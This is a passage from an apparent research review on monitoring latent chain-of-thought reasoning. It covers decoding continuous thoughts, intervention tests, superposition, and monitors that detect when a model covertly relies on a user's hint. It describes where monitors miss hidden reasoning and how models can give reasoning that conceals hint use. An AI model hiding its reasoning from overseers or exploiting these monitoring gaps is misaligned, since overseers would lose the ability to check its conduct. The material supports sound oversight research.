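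With ten tokens per state, the search might find almost any solution by chance. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. Even the lenient version of the search found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the top-ten lists don't contain just any solution. A stricter control would use wrong solutions to the same problem, built from the same numbers, because solutions to other problems mostly contain numbers that are irrelevant to the one the model is solving.

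Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the lenient search succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%. Liang and Pan found a similar limit in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), using a chain of calculations with only one valid route. CODI encoded the intermediate results when there were fewer than three steps. In longer chains, it left out the middle results and did the last step while producing the answer. The readable record therefore has gaps in long calculations, which are the ones an overseer would most want to read.

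The search sometimes fails because the model's steps differ from those in the listed solution. In one problem, the solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut apparently added all three numbers at once, so its thoughts never contained 76. In another, the solution writes 30% as 30/100, while the model seems to have represented it as "30". Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that their figures are therefore a lower bound on how much of the reasoning is readable, but these individual examples don't show how many of the failures have this explanation.

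The search also found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. Coconut's states contain 40, the correct total for the 8 weeks, and then 140. The model should have subtracted 40 from 100 to get 60, which appears only lower down the list. In this case, an overseer can use the decoded thoughts to see that the answer is wrong and roughly where the mistake happened.

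### Finding a trace without knowing the solution

An overseer usually doesn't have a reference solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds a candidate trace from the thoughts and checks it by changing numbers in the prompt.

For each thought, the method takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then finds every way to get that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing numbers from the question, from earlier results or from the top of an earlier thought's ranking. To test each candidate step, it changes one number in the question, runs the model again, and checks whether the top number in the same thought changes to the value the step would now give. It runs this test up to three times per candidate, then links the passing steps into a trace that ends in the model's answer.

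In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and ten times their combined total have been given out. In the Llama version of CODI, one thought has 17 as its top number, which either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10 could explain.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number in the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
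| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 matches every row. It also passed Dilgren and Wiegreffe's third check, which was to change 22 to 21. The method then recovers 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, completing the solution.

They ran the method on 460 problems in which every number was distinct and fitted into a single token. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, the share with a verified trace depended on how many of the three checks each step had to pass:

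- one check: 93%
- two checks: 84%
- all three checks: 67%

The strictest figure is the most informative, because a rule that requires only one pass could accept a step that the model didn't take. The wrong formula in the medals problem, for example, passes one check in three. But a correct step can fail a check if the model makes an arithmetic mistake on the changed problem or solves it in a different order.

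Other models gave weaker results. CODI's figures differed by no more than 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama, but Coconut's were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2. The larger Coconut's thoughts may have contained less reasoning, rather than reasoning that was harder to decode. In the earlier tests, this model also required the smallest share of its thoughts on GSM8K and lost the least accuracy when average thoughts replaced them.

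Verified traces were much rarer for wrong answers than for right ones, by up to 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong, and that a missing trace could serve as a warning. But part of the gap may arise because models tend to fail on longer problems, and longer traces are harder to recover even when the answer is right.

### What the arithmetic results leave open

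Forward chaining is a stronger test than reading a list of tokens, because a thought has to respond to the question in the predicted way. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the thought, since the 17 could be a readable copy that the model never uses. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their evidence is correlational. They see the decoded traces as plausible hypotheses that could help a monitor, much as written chains of thought have exposed cheating even though they aren't fully faithful. Testing whether the answer depends on a thought requires changing the vector, as other researchers have done.

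The method also depends on features that arithmetic has and most reasoning lacks. Each step must have one definite result, a small set of possible operations, and at least one input that appears in the question. The results must also differ from one another, which rules out tasks where every step ends in "true" or "false". Vocabulary projection only shows ideas that fit into one token, such as "70", so it can't show an idea like "the user hasn't authorized this payment".

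*LatentRAG* (2026) provides some evidence from another kind of task. It describes a model that searches for documents in several rounds and reasons between rounds in latent tokens. Training does not force these tokens to align with the vocabulary, but their projections still relate to the current search. The projected words are first connected to the first query, then shift towards the second query and then the answer. A single latent token can stand for a whole name, such as William Goldman. An overseer could use these projections to see what the model is looking into, but not what it has concluded about it.

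The models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study are also tiny by current standards. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* extends the comparison of latent vectors with reasoning steps to models of up to 8 billion parameters, with similarly favorable results. The main remaining doubt is about how the models were trained. Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their latent reasoning resembles them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may not work on models with a weaker language prior (a learned tendency to represent things in words), such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

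### Models with a weaker tie to language

Pretraining on text pushes a model's vectors towards single words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues demonstrated this with Soft Thinking, which lets an ordinary language model reason in vectors without further training. Instead of picking one token, the model feeds itself an average of all the token embeddings eₖ, weighted by their probabilities pₖ:

next input = Σₖ pₖeₖ

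Most blends in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters, were close to a single token, though a blend could in principle carry several lines of reasoning at once. When the researchers replaced a blend with its most likely token, the hidden states barely changed (their average cosine similarity was 0.996). The more evenly mixed blends tended to reflect uncertainty about punctuation or prepositions. An overseer who recorded the top token at each step would lose very little.

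The tendency grows during pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal blends of random tokens to successive saved versions of Pythia 1B. Early versions spread their final probabilities over much of the vocabulary, and later ones increasingly concentrated them on one token. Fine-tuning GPT-2 as a Coconut model didn't undo the tendency.

They then trained small Coconut models from scratch, with no language pretraining, on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. These models did depend on their thoughts, and a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. The projections also differed from those of the fine-tuned GPT-2, in which the final answer dominated from the start. In the models trained from scratch, each thought gave most weight to the correct next category but substantial weight to others the model could have moved to.

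So the thoughts stayed readable here under a weaker language prior, but the weaker prior made the top token a worse summary of them. An overseer would need the whole list of tokens, and even that wouldn't show whether the model was pursuing several paths or was unsure about one. The task also favored projection, because every category was a single symbol and training used the thoughts to predict particular categories.

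Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, found that the distance between successive thoughts grows sharply partway through Coconut's reasoning on maths problems. They interpret this as the model exploring several paths, but distance can't show what the thoughts contain, and they acknowledge that linking such movements to reasoning would take causal tests.

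Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, varied the training itself. They trained GPT-2 to solve GSM8K problems with latent thoughts in several ways, froze each model, and then trained a new decoder to write out step Sₜ of the solution from thought Lₜ. The decoder's average loss gives a limit on how uncertain the step remains once the thought is known:

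average of −log q(Sₜ | Lₜ) ≥ H(Sₜ | Lₜ)

Here q is the probability the decoder gives to the correct step, and H is the remaining uncertainty. A low loss therefore proves that the thought contains information about the step, but a high loss is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since the decoder may just decode that model's thoughts poorly.

When training used only the final answer, the loss was high and the continuous thoughts drifted away from the region that written reasoning occupies. Replacing written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, as Coconut does, lowered the loss. Adding a decoder during training, as SIM-CoT does, lowered it further. In every version, later thoughts were harder to decode than earlier ones.

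Accuracy followed the same order. The model trained only on answers reached 18.3%, no better than a model with no reasoning (18.7%), while staged training reached 31.2% and the version with a decoder up to 39.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy depends on how much of the written reasoning its thoughts preserve. If so, developers would have to keep thoughts readable to make them work, which would help oversight. But the unreadable models in this study also had low accuracy. The study doesn't include a model that reasons well in a way unlike the written solutions, and its decoder would have given such a model a low readability score anyway.

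#### Looped models

Looped language models come closest to that missing case. They run the same block of layers several times before writing each token, and many of them learn to do so during pretraining, without written solutions as training targets for the loop. Fortune's report about OpenAI's Astra concerned this kind of design, but the open models that outsiders can examine are far smaller.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) decodes the internal state of eight looped models, with up to 3.5 billion parameters, after every pass through the loop. Every pass ends at the same point in the network, so the model's own output layer can decode the result directly. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after the first pass. Later passes mostly increased the model's confidence in tokens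 it had already chosen. This pattern changed little on harder maths problems.

That is mildly reassuring for an overseer, since most of these models show no sign of working through a long hidden argument before each word. But the method only shows which word is coming next. Later positions can also draw on the states inside the loop, so a pass that doesn't change the next word may still affect a later one.

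Huginn was the exception. Of the looped models, it seems to make the most use of its extra passes. Only 33% of its tokens had settled after the first pass, and it needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to settle 90%. Its predictions also changed more often when sums involved longer numbers, as one would expect if the loop were doing real calculation. Yet when Lu and colleagues tried in 2025 to read intermediate steps from Huginn as it did arithmetic, they found little sign of a readable chain of thought, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) takes this as a warning that readability depends partly on the decoding tool. A better tool might find steps in Huginn that projection misses.

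## Intervention studies: does the decoded content drive the answer?

A thought can decode to the right intermediate result without affecting the answer. If a thought on the problem about John decodes to 1200, the model may divide that 1200 by 20 to get 60, or it may work out 60 from the question without using the 1200.

To test whether the decoded content drives the answer, researchers change the thought and keep everything else the same. They might replace it with a thought from a similar problem in which the first result was 1600. If the model then answers 1600 / 20 = 80, that is the best evidence that it uses the number in the thought. If it still answers 60, either it didn't use the thought or it had the same information somewhere else. An unrelated answer, such as 7, would show only that the change disrupted the model.

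### Replacing a vector with its own sentence

Hwang and colleagues ran their sentence-space models in two modes, and comparing them serves as an intervention of this kind. Discretized mode passes each predicted vector through text before the model reads it, while Continuous mode skips that step. If the vector contains information that the model needs but the sentence omits, accuracy should be lower in Discretized mode. Each cell below gives accuracy in Discretized mode, then Continuous mode.

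| Type of embedding | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Contextual | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Contextual with contrastive loss | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Semantic input, contextual output | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |

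Continuous mode leads in half of the 16 comparisons, but never by more than 4.5 points. For plain contextual embeddings, the two modes score within 2 points of each other on every task. On GSM8K, the 1.6-point gap is about 21 of the 1,319 test problems and could easily be due to chance.

The near-equal scores suggest that the decoded sentences contain most of what these models need for the next step. An overseer who read them would probably miss little that affects accuracy. This conclusion about oversight is an inference, because Hwang and colleagues were comparing accuracy and compute, not looking for hidden content.

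One reason for caution is that turning a vector into text and back removes small errors, as the noise tests showed, and this could hide a loss of useful content. If a model lost 3 points because the sentence left something out and gained 3 because the new vector was cleaner, its score would not change. The semantic embeddings' 9-point advantage in Discretized mode on GSM8K shows that such gains can be large.

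Encoding the sentence again may also add information. A contextual encoder also processes the question and the earlier steps, so it can restore details that the sentence left out. A semantic encoder processes only the sentence, which makes the semantic row a cleaner test. Continuous mode leads there by at most 2.4 points, but those vectors were also the least likely to contain anything beyond the sentence. In the bottom row, the model was trained on semantic embeddings but receives its own contextual ones in Continuous mode. That mismatch probably explains part of the large drops on GSM8K and Blocksworld.

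A sentence-space model trained like Coconut might lose much more in Discretized mode than Hwang and colleagues' models did. They trained their models on the encoder's vectors for the correct earlier steps, not on the models' own predictions, so training never rewarded a predicted vector for carrying extra information to a later step. Coconut's training does reward this, because later text depends on the thoughts the model has fed back to itself.

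Finally, the two modes could reach the same accuracy by solving different problems, and a model could behave differently in the few cases an overseer cares about most. Comparing the modes' answers problem by problem would be a better test.

### Swapping thoughts between questions

Coconut has no encoder that could turn a sentence back into a thought, so researchers have to intervene in other ways. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in words or in five continuous thoughts. They then swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and checked how the answers changed.

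| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

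With someone else's written reasoning, two of the models did no better than guessing among four options. With someone else's thoughts, accuracy barely moved.

Zhang and colleagues also tried steering the models. They trained a probe to recognize harmful requests from hidden states, then made the smallest change to those states that stopped the probe from recognizing the requests. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the model's output had changed as intended. For Llama 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they changed the written reasoning and 5% when they changed the thoughts. The figures were 58% and 0% for Llama 2 7B, but nearly equal for Qwen, at 12% and 10%. A similar attempt to give Llama 3's answers a happier personality raised the success rate from 26% to 100% through written reasoning, but only from 3% to 3.75% through thoughts.

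Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the thoughts are "uninterpretable placeholders" reasonably describes these models on these tasks, but it is too broad to apply to Coconut in general. The models learned to use thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut's answer was nearly always fixed before the first thought. That training would not have taught them to put useful information about an MMLU question into a thought. The comparison may also exaggerate the role of written reasoning, because a written chain often ends by favoring an option, so swapping it can give the model a wrong answer to copy. Swapping the thoughts still changed 8% to 23% of the answers, so they had some influence.

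*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports similar results for four models that reason about images. For each model, at least one way of replacing the thoughts with uninformative ones left accuracy roughly unchanged. The study also tries hiding the relevant part of the input image during training, because a model that can get everything it needs from the prompt may never learn to use its thoughts.

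### Removing one thought at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* found that removing a latent thought tended to change the answer more often on arithmetic problems than on commonsense questions. The study covered Coconut and CODI versions of three models with up to about 4 billion parameters. It set one of six thoughts to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the answer changed. Several models changed 10% to 20% of their GSM8K answers or more, depending on the thought, while the rate on CommonsenseQA mostly stayed below 10%.

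A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally produces, so some of these changes could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the thought's content. To check, the researchers tried five other replacements on one CODI model, including the average thought and the average thought with random noise added. The absolute rates varied, but the same thoughts tended to matter most. The method can still underestimate how much a model uses its thoughts, because another thought may hold a copy of the removed information.

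They also measured how a change to thought t affects what the model would answer if it stopped at a later thought s:

influence of t on s = average KL(normal answer probabilities at s ‖ answer probabilities at s after changing t)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. In written reasoning, most of the influence ran from each step to the next. In latent reasoning, much of it skipped intermediate thoughts, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last. This is a problem for an overseer who decodes the thoughts in order and reads them as a step-by-step argument. Even if the third decoded thought seems to follow from the second, the model may have computed it mostly from the first.

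### Putting a different number in a thought

Removing a thought can show that it matters, but not that its decoded content does. In a short research sprint in 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, tested the content directly. They used a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and maths problems with a fixed structure. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people:

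3 + 5 = 8
8 × 2 = 16
8 + 16 = 24

Vocabulary projection found the 8 in the third thought and the 16 in the fifth. Cywinski and colleagues then replaced each of these thoughts with an average thought from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate result, and fell noticeably if they had a different one. Replacing the other thoughts this way made no difference, so they didn't seem to hold anything specific to the problem.

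Next, the researchers checked whether inserting a new number produced the matching answer. Replacing 16 with 20, for example, should give 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than it did with a random vector, though still not very often. The difference shows that the change hadn't merely disrupted the model. Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector, while the question still implied the original answer.

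They therefore ran another test in which the model couldn't get the answer from the question. They averaged the question's activations over 50 versions with different numbers, which preserved the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact question. Thoughts from other problems worked equally well if those problems had the same intermediate results, but didn't help if the results differed.

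This is the strongest evidence in these studies that decoded content can drive an answer. The model used the numbers an overseer would read in the third and fifth thoughts. But the thoughts alone restored a little over a third of the normal accuracy, so the model was also relying on the question.

### A readable thought that does nothing

Some thoughts contain a correct result that the model doesn't appear to use. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the calculation is:

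6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5
5 × 4 + 1 = 21

The intermediate result, here 5, was readable in all six thoughts. To see which thoughts affected the answer, Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original hidden state at one position. Restoring the first thought corrected about 80% of the answers, and restoring the second about 70%. Restoring any later thought corrected none.

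They also blocked the final answer's access to all but one of the thoughts. Any one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the accuracy, but neither the fifth nor the sixth did. The third and fourth thoughts therefore held a usable copy of the result. Restoring them had done nothing, probably because the first two thoughts still contained the wrong number. The fifth and sixth failed both tests, so an overseer could read a correct result from them that the model apparently didn't use.

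The last input, however, went directly from the question to the answer, and restoring the thoughts did not undo the effect of changing that input. In the example, an overseer would find the 5 in the thoughts but no record of the model combining it with 4.

Decoding misses most intermediate results in longer chains, and Liang and Pan offer a partly reassuring explanation. Their task uses remainders modulo 50, so many steps erase information. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), whatever the previous number was. Early results often stop affecting the answer, so the model can succeed with only the last one or two. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step erases information. Accuracy on long chains fell sharply in that case, and even the late results could no longer be decoded. A gap in the decoded trace may therefore sometimes mean that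 the missing step no longer affected the answer, not that the model hid it.

The most influential thoughts differ between studies. They were the first two in Liang and Pan's model, but the third and fifth in Cywinski and colleagues'. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) identify early thoughts as hubs through which researchers can steer the model, according to *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026). An overseer can't assume that the same position will matter in every model or task.

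### Several lines of reasoning in one vector

So far, each thought has held at most one intermediate result. Hao and colleagues suggested that a continuous thought could also hold several possible next steps at once, which researchers call superposition. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a Transformer could use superposition to search a graph efficiently.

Consider a network with the arrows A → B, A → C, B → D and C → E, plus a separate arrow F → G. The task is to say whether someone starting at A can reach E or G. A model reasoning in words might try A, B and D, hit a dead end, then go back and try C and E. Zhu and colleagues' model follows both branches at the same time:

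thought 0 = A
thought 1 = (A + B + C) / √3
thought 2 = (A + B + C + D + E) / √5

Each letter here stands for that node's vector. These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and dividing by the square root keeps each thought at length 1. In general, if V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, then:

thought c = (1 / √|V_c|) · Σ (vectors of the nodes in V_c)

The model answers by comparing the last thought with the two options. Thought 2 has an overlap of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with E and none with G, so the answer is E.

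Two layers are enough for this. The first attaches each arrow's start and end nodes to the token that represents the arrow. The second finds arrows whose start node is already in the thought and adds their end nodes to it. A filter then removes weak traces of other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

The number of thoughts needed is about the network's diameter, which is the longest distance between two connected nodes. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. A network of 100 nodes with a diameter of 5 would therefore need about 5 thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 written steps using that method. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, so the true advantage could be smaller.

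A decoder that prints one sentence per thought would give a misleading account of this search. B and C have equal weight in thought 1, so the decoder might print "A leads to B" and leave out C. For thought 2 it might print "C leads to E", which doesn't follow from "A leads to B". Or it might print "B leads to D", and the overseer would think the model had reached a dead end.

The same omission could be more serious if a thought combined "ask the user for permission" with "go ahead without asking", because the decoder might print only the first. In Zhu and colleagues' network, an overseer could avoid this by measuring the thought's overlap with every node, but there is no comparably short list of all the sentences a thought might represent.

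#### Do trained models do this?

Some small models seem to represent several alternatives at once in their continuous thoughts. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with one symbol per category. It solved nearly every puzzle, compared with about 75% for a model of the same size that reasoned in words and 83% for a 12-layer one. Its thoughts overlapped more with reachable categories than with unreachable ones, and most of all with those it had just reached. Training named only the correct next category, so the model hadn't learned this from examples that listed the alternatives.

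Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found no such search in their fine-tuned GPT-2, which scored 99.0% on ProsQA with its thoughts and 96.6% without them. The number of layers made a large difference among the models they trained from scratch.

| Layers | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | −80.7 |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | −80.2 |
| 8 | 80.7% | 62.8% | −17.9 |
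| 12 | 61.6% | 63.0% | +1.4 |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to find shortcuts that make the search unnecessary. They think pretraining adds to this by pulling models towards single tokens. If they are right, superposition is mostly a concern for small models trained from scratch.

The 12-layer model had learned the task badly, since guessing between two options would give 50%. It may have not used its thoughts because training went wrong, rather than because it had found a good shortcut. The two-layer model scored far below 50% without its thoughts, which suggests that it often failed to name either option. Some of the drop in its score may therefore come from the unfamiliar input format rather than the lost information.

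A model that appears to be searching may not be. Aswal and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the thoughts that Coconut feeds back with fixed, learned tokens. Both models gave more weight to the correct branch with each successive thought, which Hao and colleagues had taken as a sign of parallel search. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on feeding thoughts back, though both models could still be doing some kind of search, since the fixed tokens can gather information inside the network. Both models also put most of the weight on nodes that led to the right answer, whereas a real superposition would keep the wrong candidates as well.

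The result also depends on the measurement tool. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* scores superposition on yes-or-no questions as the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so 60% and 40% would give 0.4. The score was low from the first thought when the researchers used the model's own answer probabilities, but it stayed much higher until the last thought when they used a separate probe. A model can therefore seem committed to one answer while its thoughts still contain information about the other, which an overseer who looked only at the model's preferred answer would miss.

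Hwang and colleagues' results suggest little superposition in their sentence-space models. Forcing each vector through a single sentence should disrupt a parallel search, but it lowered ProsQA scores by at most 2.4 points. This small drop appeared with all four types of embedding, so a weak effect is possible.

### Differences between tasks and training methods

Aswal and colleagues compared several ways of training GPT-2 on the same two tasks, then removed all the thoughts. Each cell gives accuracy with thoughts, then without them.

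| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens in place of thoughts | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| Coconut with the training stages mixed | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |

The studies agree most on the effect of the task. In models that start from ordinary pretraining, thoughts have little effect on logic puzzles and general knowledge questions but matter in arithmetic. Cywinski and colleagues confirmed this with a single model that could answer directly or use thoughts. The thoughts raised its accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 15.6 points on MultiArith, another set of maths problems, but made no real difference on CommonsenseQA. The task can't be the whole explanation, though, because small models trained from scratch depend on their thoughts for the logic puzzles in ProsQA.

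The effect of removing thoughts also depends on the training method. On GSM8K, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by 28 points for Coconut and 16 for CODI, and removing single thoughts also changed Coconut's answers more often. CODI seems better able to answer directly from the question, without the thoughts. When Aswal and colleagues corrupted the question and then restored parts of the original run, restoring the question's hidden states worked very well for CODI. Restoring all the thoughts together worked even better, while restoring single thoughts had only small effects.

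Oddly, the mixed-stage version of Coconut did better on GSM8K without its continuous thoughts. Its training included written solutions throughout, so it may have gone back to writing out its steps when it had no thoughts. If so, the test compared continuous reasoning with written reasoning rather than with no reasoning.

Aswal and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how much a thought influences the answer, not just whether the model uses it. A model that can answer correctly without its thoughts, by a second route, may still use them when they are available. But on ProsQA, restoring the thoughts after corrupting the question also had no effect, so the simpler conclusion that the model doesn't use them holds for that task.

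A thought that doesn't affect the answer could still be useful to an overseer. If a model copied its answer from a leaked key and an unused thought decoded to "the key lists 60", the overseer would learn about the leak. But a developer couldn't rely on such a thought staying accurate. Further training could change or erase it without affecting the model's answers, so the training wouldn't correct the error.

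## Monitoring experiments: detecting hint use and planted misbehaviour

Another way to test oversight is to give a model a behaviour worth catching, record when it happens, and score a monitor on how well it finds those cases. The monitor doesn't have to recover the model's reasoning as long as its verdict is right. Researchers have run many such tests on written reasoning but very few on reasoning in vectors. Ferreira and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, testing whether monitors could tell when a model's answer depended on a hint.

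### What counts as relying on a hint

The hint is a remark added to the question, in which the user suggests an answer and asks for the model's opinion. Ferreira and colleagues run the model with and without this remark and label the hinted run as follows:

Y = 1 if (answer with hint = hint) and (answer without hint ≠ answer with hint)

Y = 0 otherwise

Take the problem about John, where the correct answer is 60 and the user suggests 60.

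| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Relied on the hint? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Yes |
| 60 | 60 | No, the answer didn't change |
| 40 | 40 | No, the model ignored the hint |
| 40 | 45 | No, the answer changed to something else |

The monitor sees only the hinted run. It therefore can't tell the first two rows apart from the answer alone.

The hint in these tests is always correct. If it were wrong, a monitor could catch nearly every case of hint use just by checking whether the answer matched the hint, because the models rarely reach a given wrong answer by themselves (less than 1% of the time in maths and 10% in question answering).

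When hints are correct, a model can count as relying on the hint only if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. So once a monitor has checked that the answer matches the hint, it only has to work out whether the model would have failed without help. A model that copies the hint on a question it could have solved is labelled "not reliant", though an overseer worried about a leaked answer key would probably want to catch that too.

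### The models and the monitors

Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B: one that answers immediately, one that reasons in words, a CODI model and a SIM-CoT model. Both latent models use six continuous thoughts. For maths they used GSM8K, with steps written as bare equations. For question answering they used ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with human-written explanations. The models learned to write only the facts that support the right answer, usually in about two sentences.

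The existing latent models were unsuitable for these tests because they handled hints badly. Giving CODI the right answer as a hint lowered its accuracy on maths problems from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned every model on a mix of questions with and without hints. The hints were always right in maths, and right between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the time in question answering, depending on the model. After fine-tuning, CODI scored 54.4% on maths without hints and 94.5% with them, and the other models also learned to follow hints. The researchers saved copies of the models during training so that they could test monitors on models that relied on hints at different rates.

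They used four kinds of monitor:

- Exact match flags every answer that equals the hint.
- A prompted monitor, Qwen3-14B, reads the written reasoning and judges whether the hint steered the answer.
- A fine-tuned text monitor learns from labelled examples. It reads the hinted question and the answer, along with any written reasoning. For the latent models it can also read a verbalized version of the thoughts, either the top ten tokens from vocabulary projection or the output of SIM-CoT's decoder.
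- A probe reads the model's hidden states at the answer tokens.

The probe is slightly more elaborate than a standard linear one. In each of six layers, it gives every answer token i a score vᵢ and a weight wᵢ, both computed from that token's hidden state, and adds them up:

layer score = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where the weights add up to 1

A final linear step combines the six layers into one score.

Exact match is a weak baseline once a model follows hints reliably. Suppose that, out of 100 maths problems, CODI gets 54 right either way, 40 right only with the hint, and 6 wrong even with it. Exact match flags all 40 reliant cases but also 54 of the 60 others. For a monitor that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the true positive and true negative rates:

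(40/40 + 6/60) / 2 = 0.55

### Maths: the working gives the hint away

When a model reasoned in equations and relied on the hint, its equations often led to a different answer from the one it gave. In one case, the last step came to 80, but the model gave the hinted answer, 60. Ferreira and colleagues found such a mismatch in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. A rule that flagged only these mismatches would have an AUROC of about (0.79 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.88, the same as the prompted monitor's.

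The table gives average AUROCs on each original dataset and on a new one that neither the models nor the monitors had trained on. SVAMP contains other maths problems, and SIQA contains questions about social situations. The figures for GSM8K and ECQA are calculated from the scores on new data and the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | What the trained monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
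|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Projected tokens and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
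| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Projected tokens and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoded steps and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

For both latent models, adding the projected tokens raised the GSM8K score from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. This is direct evidence that text recovered from continuous thoughts can give an overseer information about a model's behaviour that the answer doesn't. The tokens are often numbers from the calculation, so the monitor may be detecting the same kind of mismatch. But the monitor needed training on labelled cases to do this, and a person reading the same tokens might not notice anything.

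### Question answering: the reasoning fits the hint

A model can usually find some fact to support almost any answer to an everyday question, whereas an equation has one correct result. On ECQA, only 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint had a visible mismatch between reasoning and answer, compared with 7% of the other cases. In one of the few clear examples, the model reasoned that people use a comforter in the bedroom and then picked "living room". More often, the hinted option appeared in the reasoning, which had no obvious flaw.

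To check this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by replacing the reasoning in every reliant case with reasoning from a random question. The text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, so the monitor could use a mismatch when there was one.

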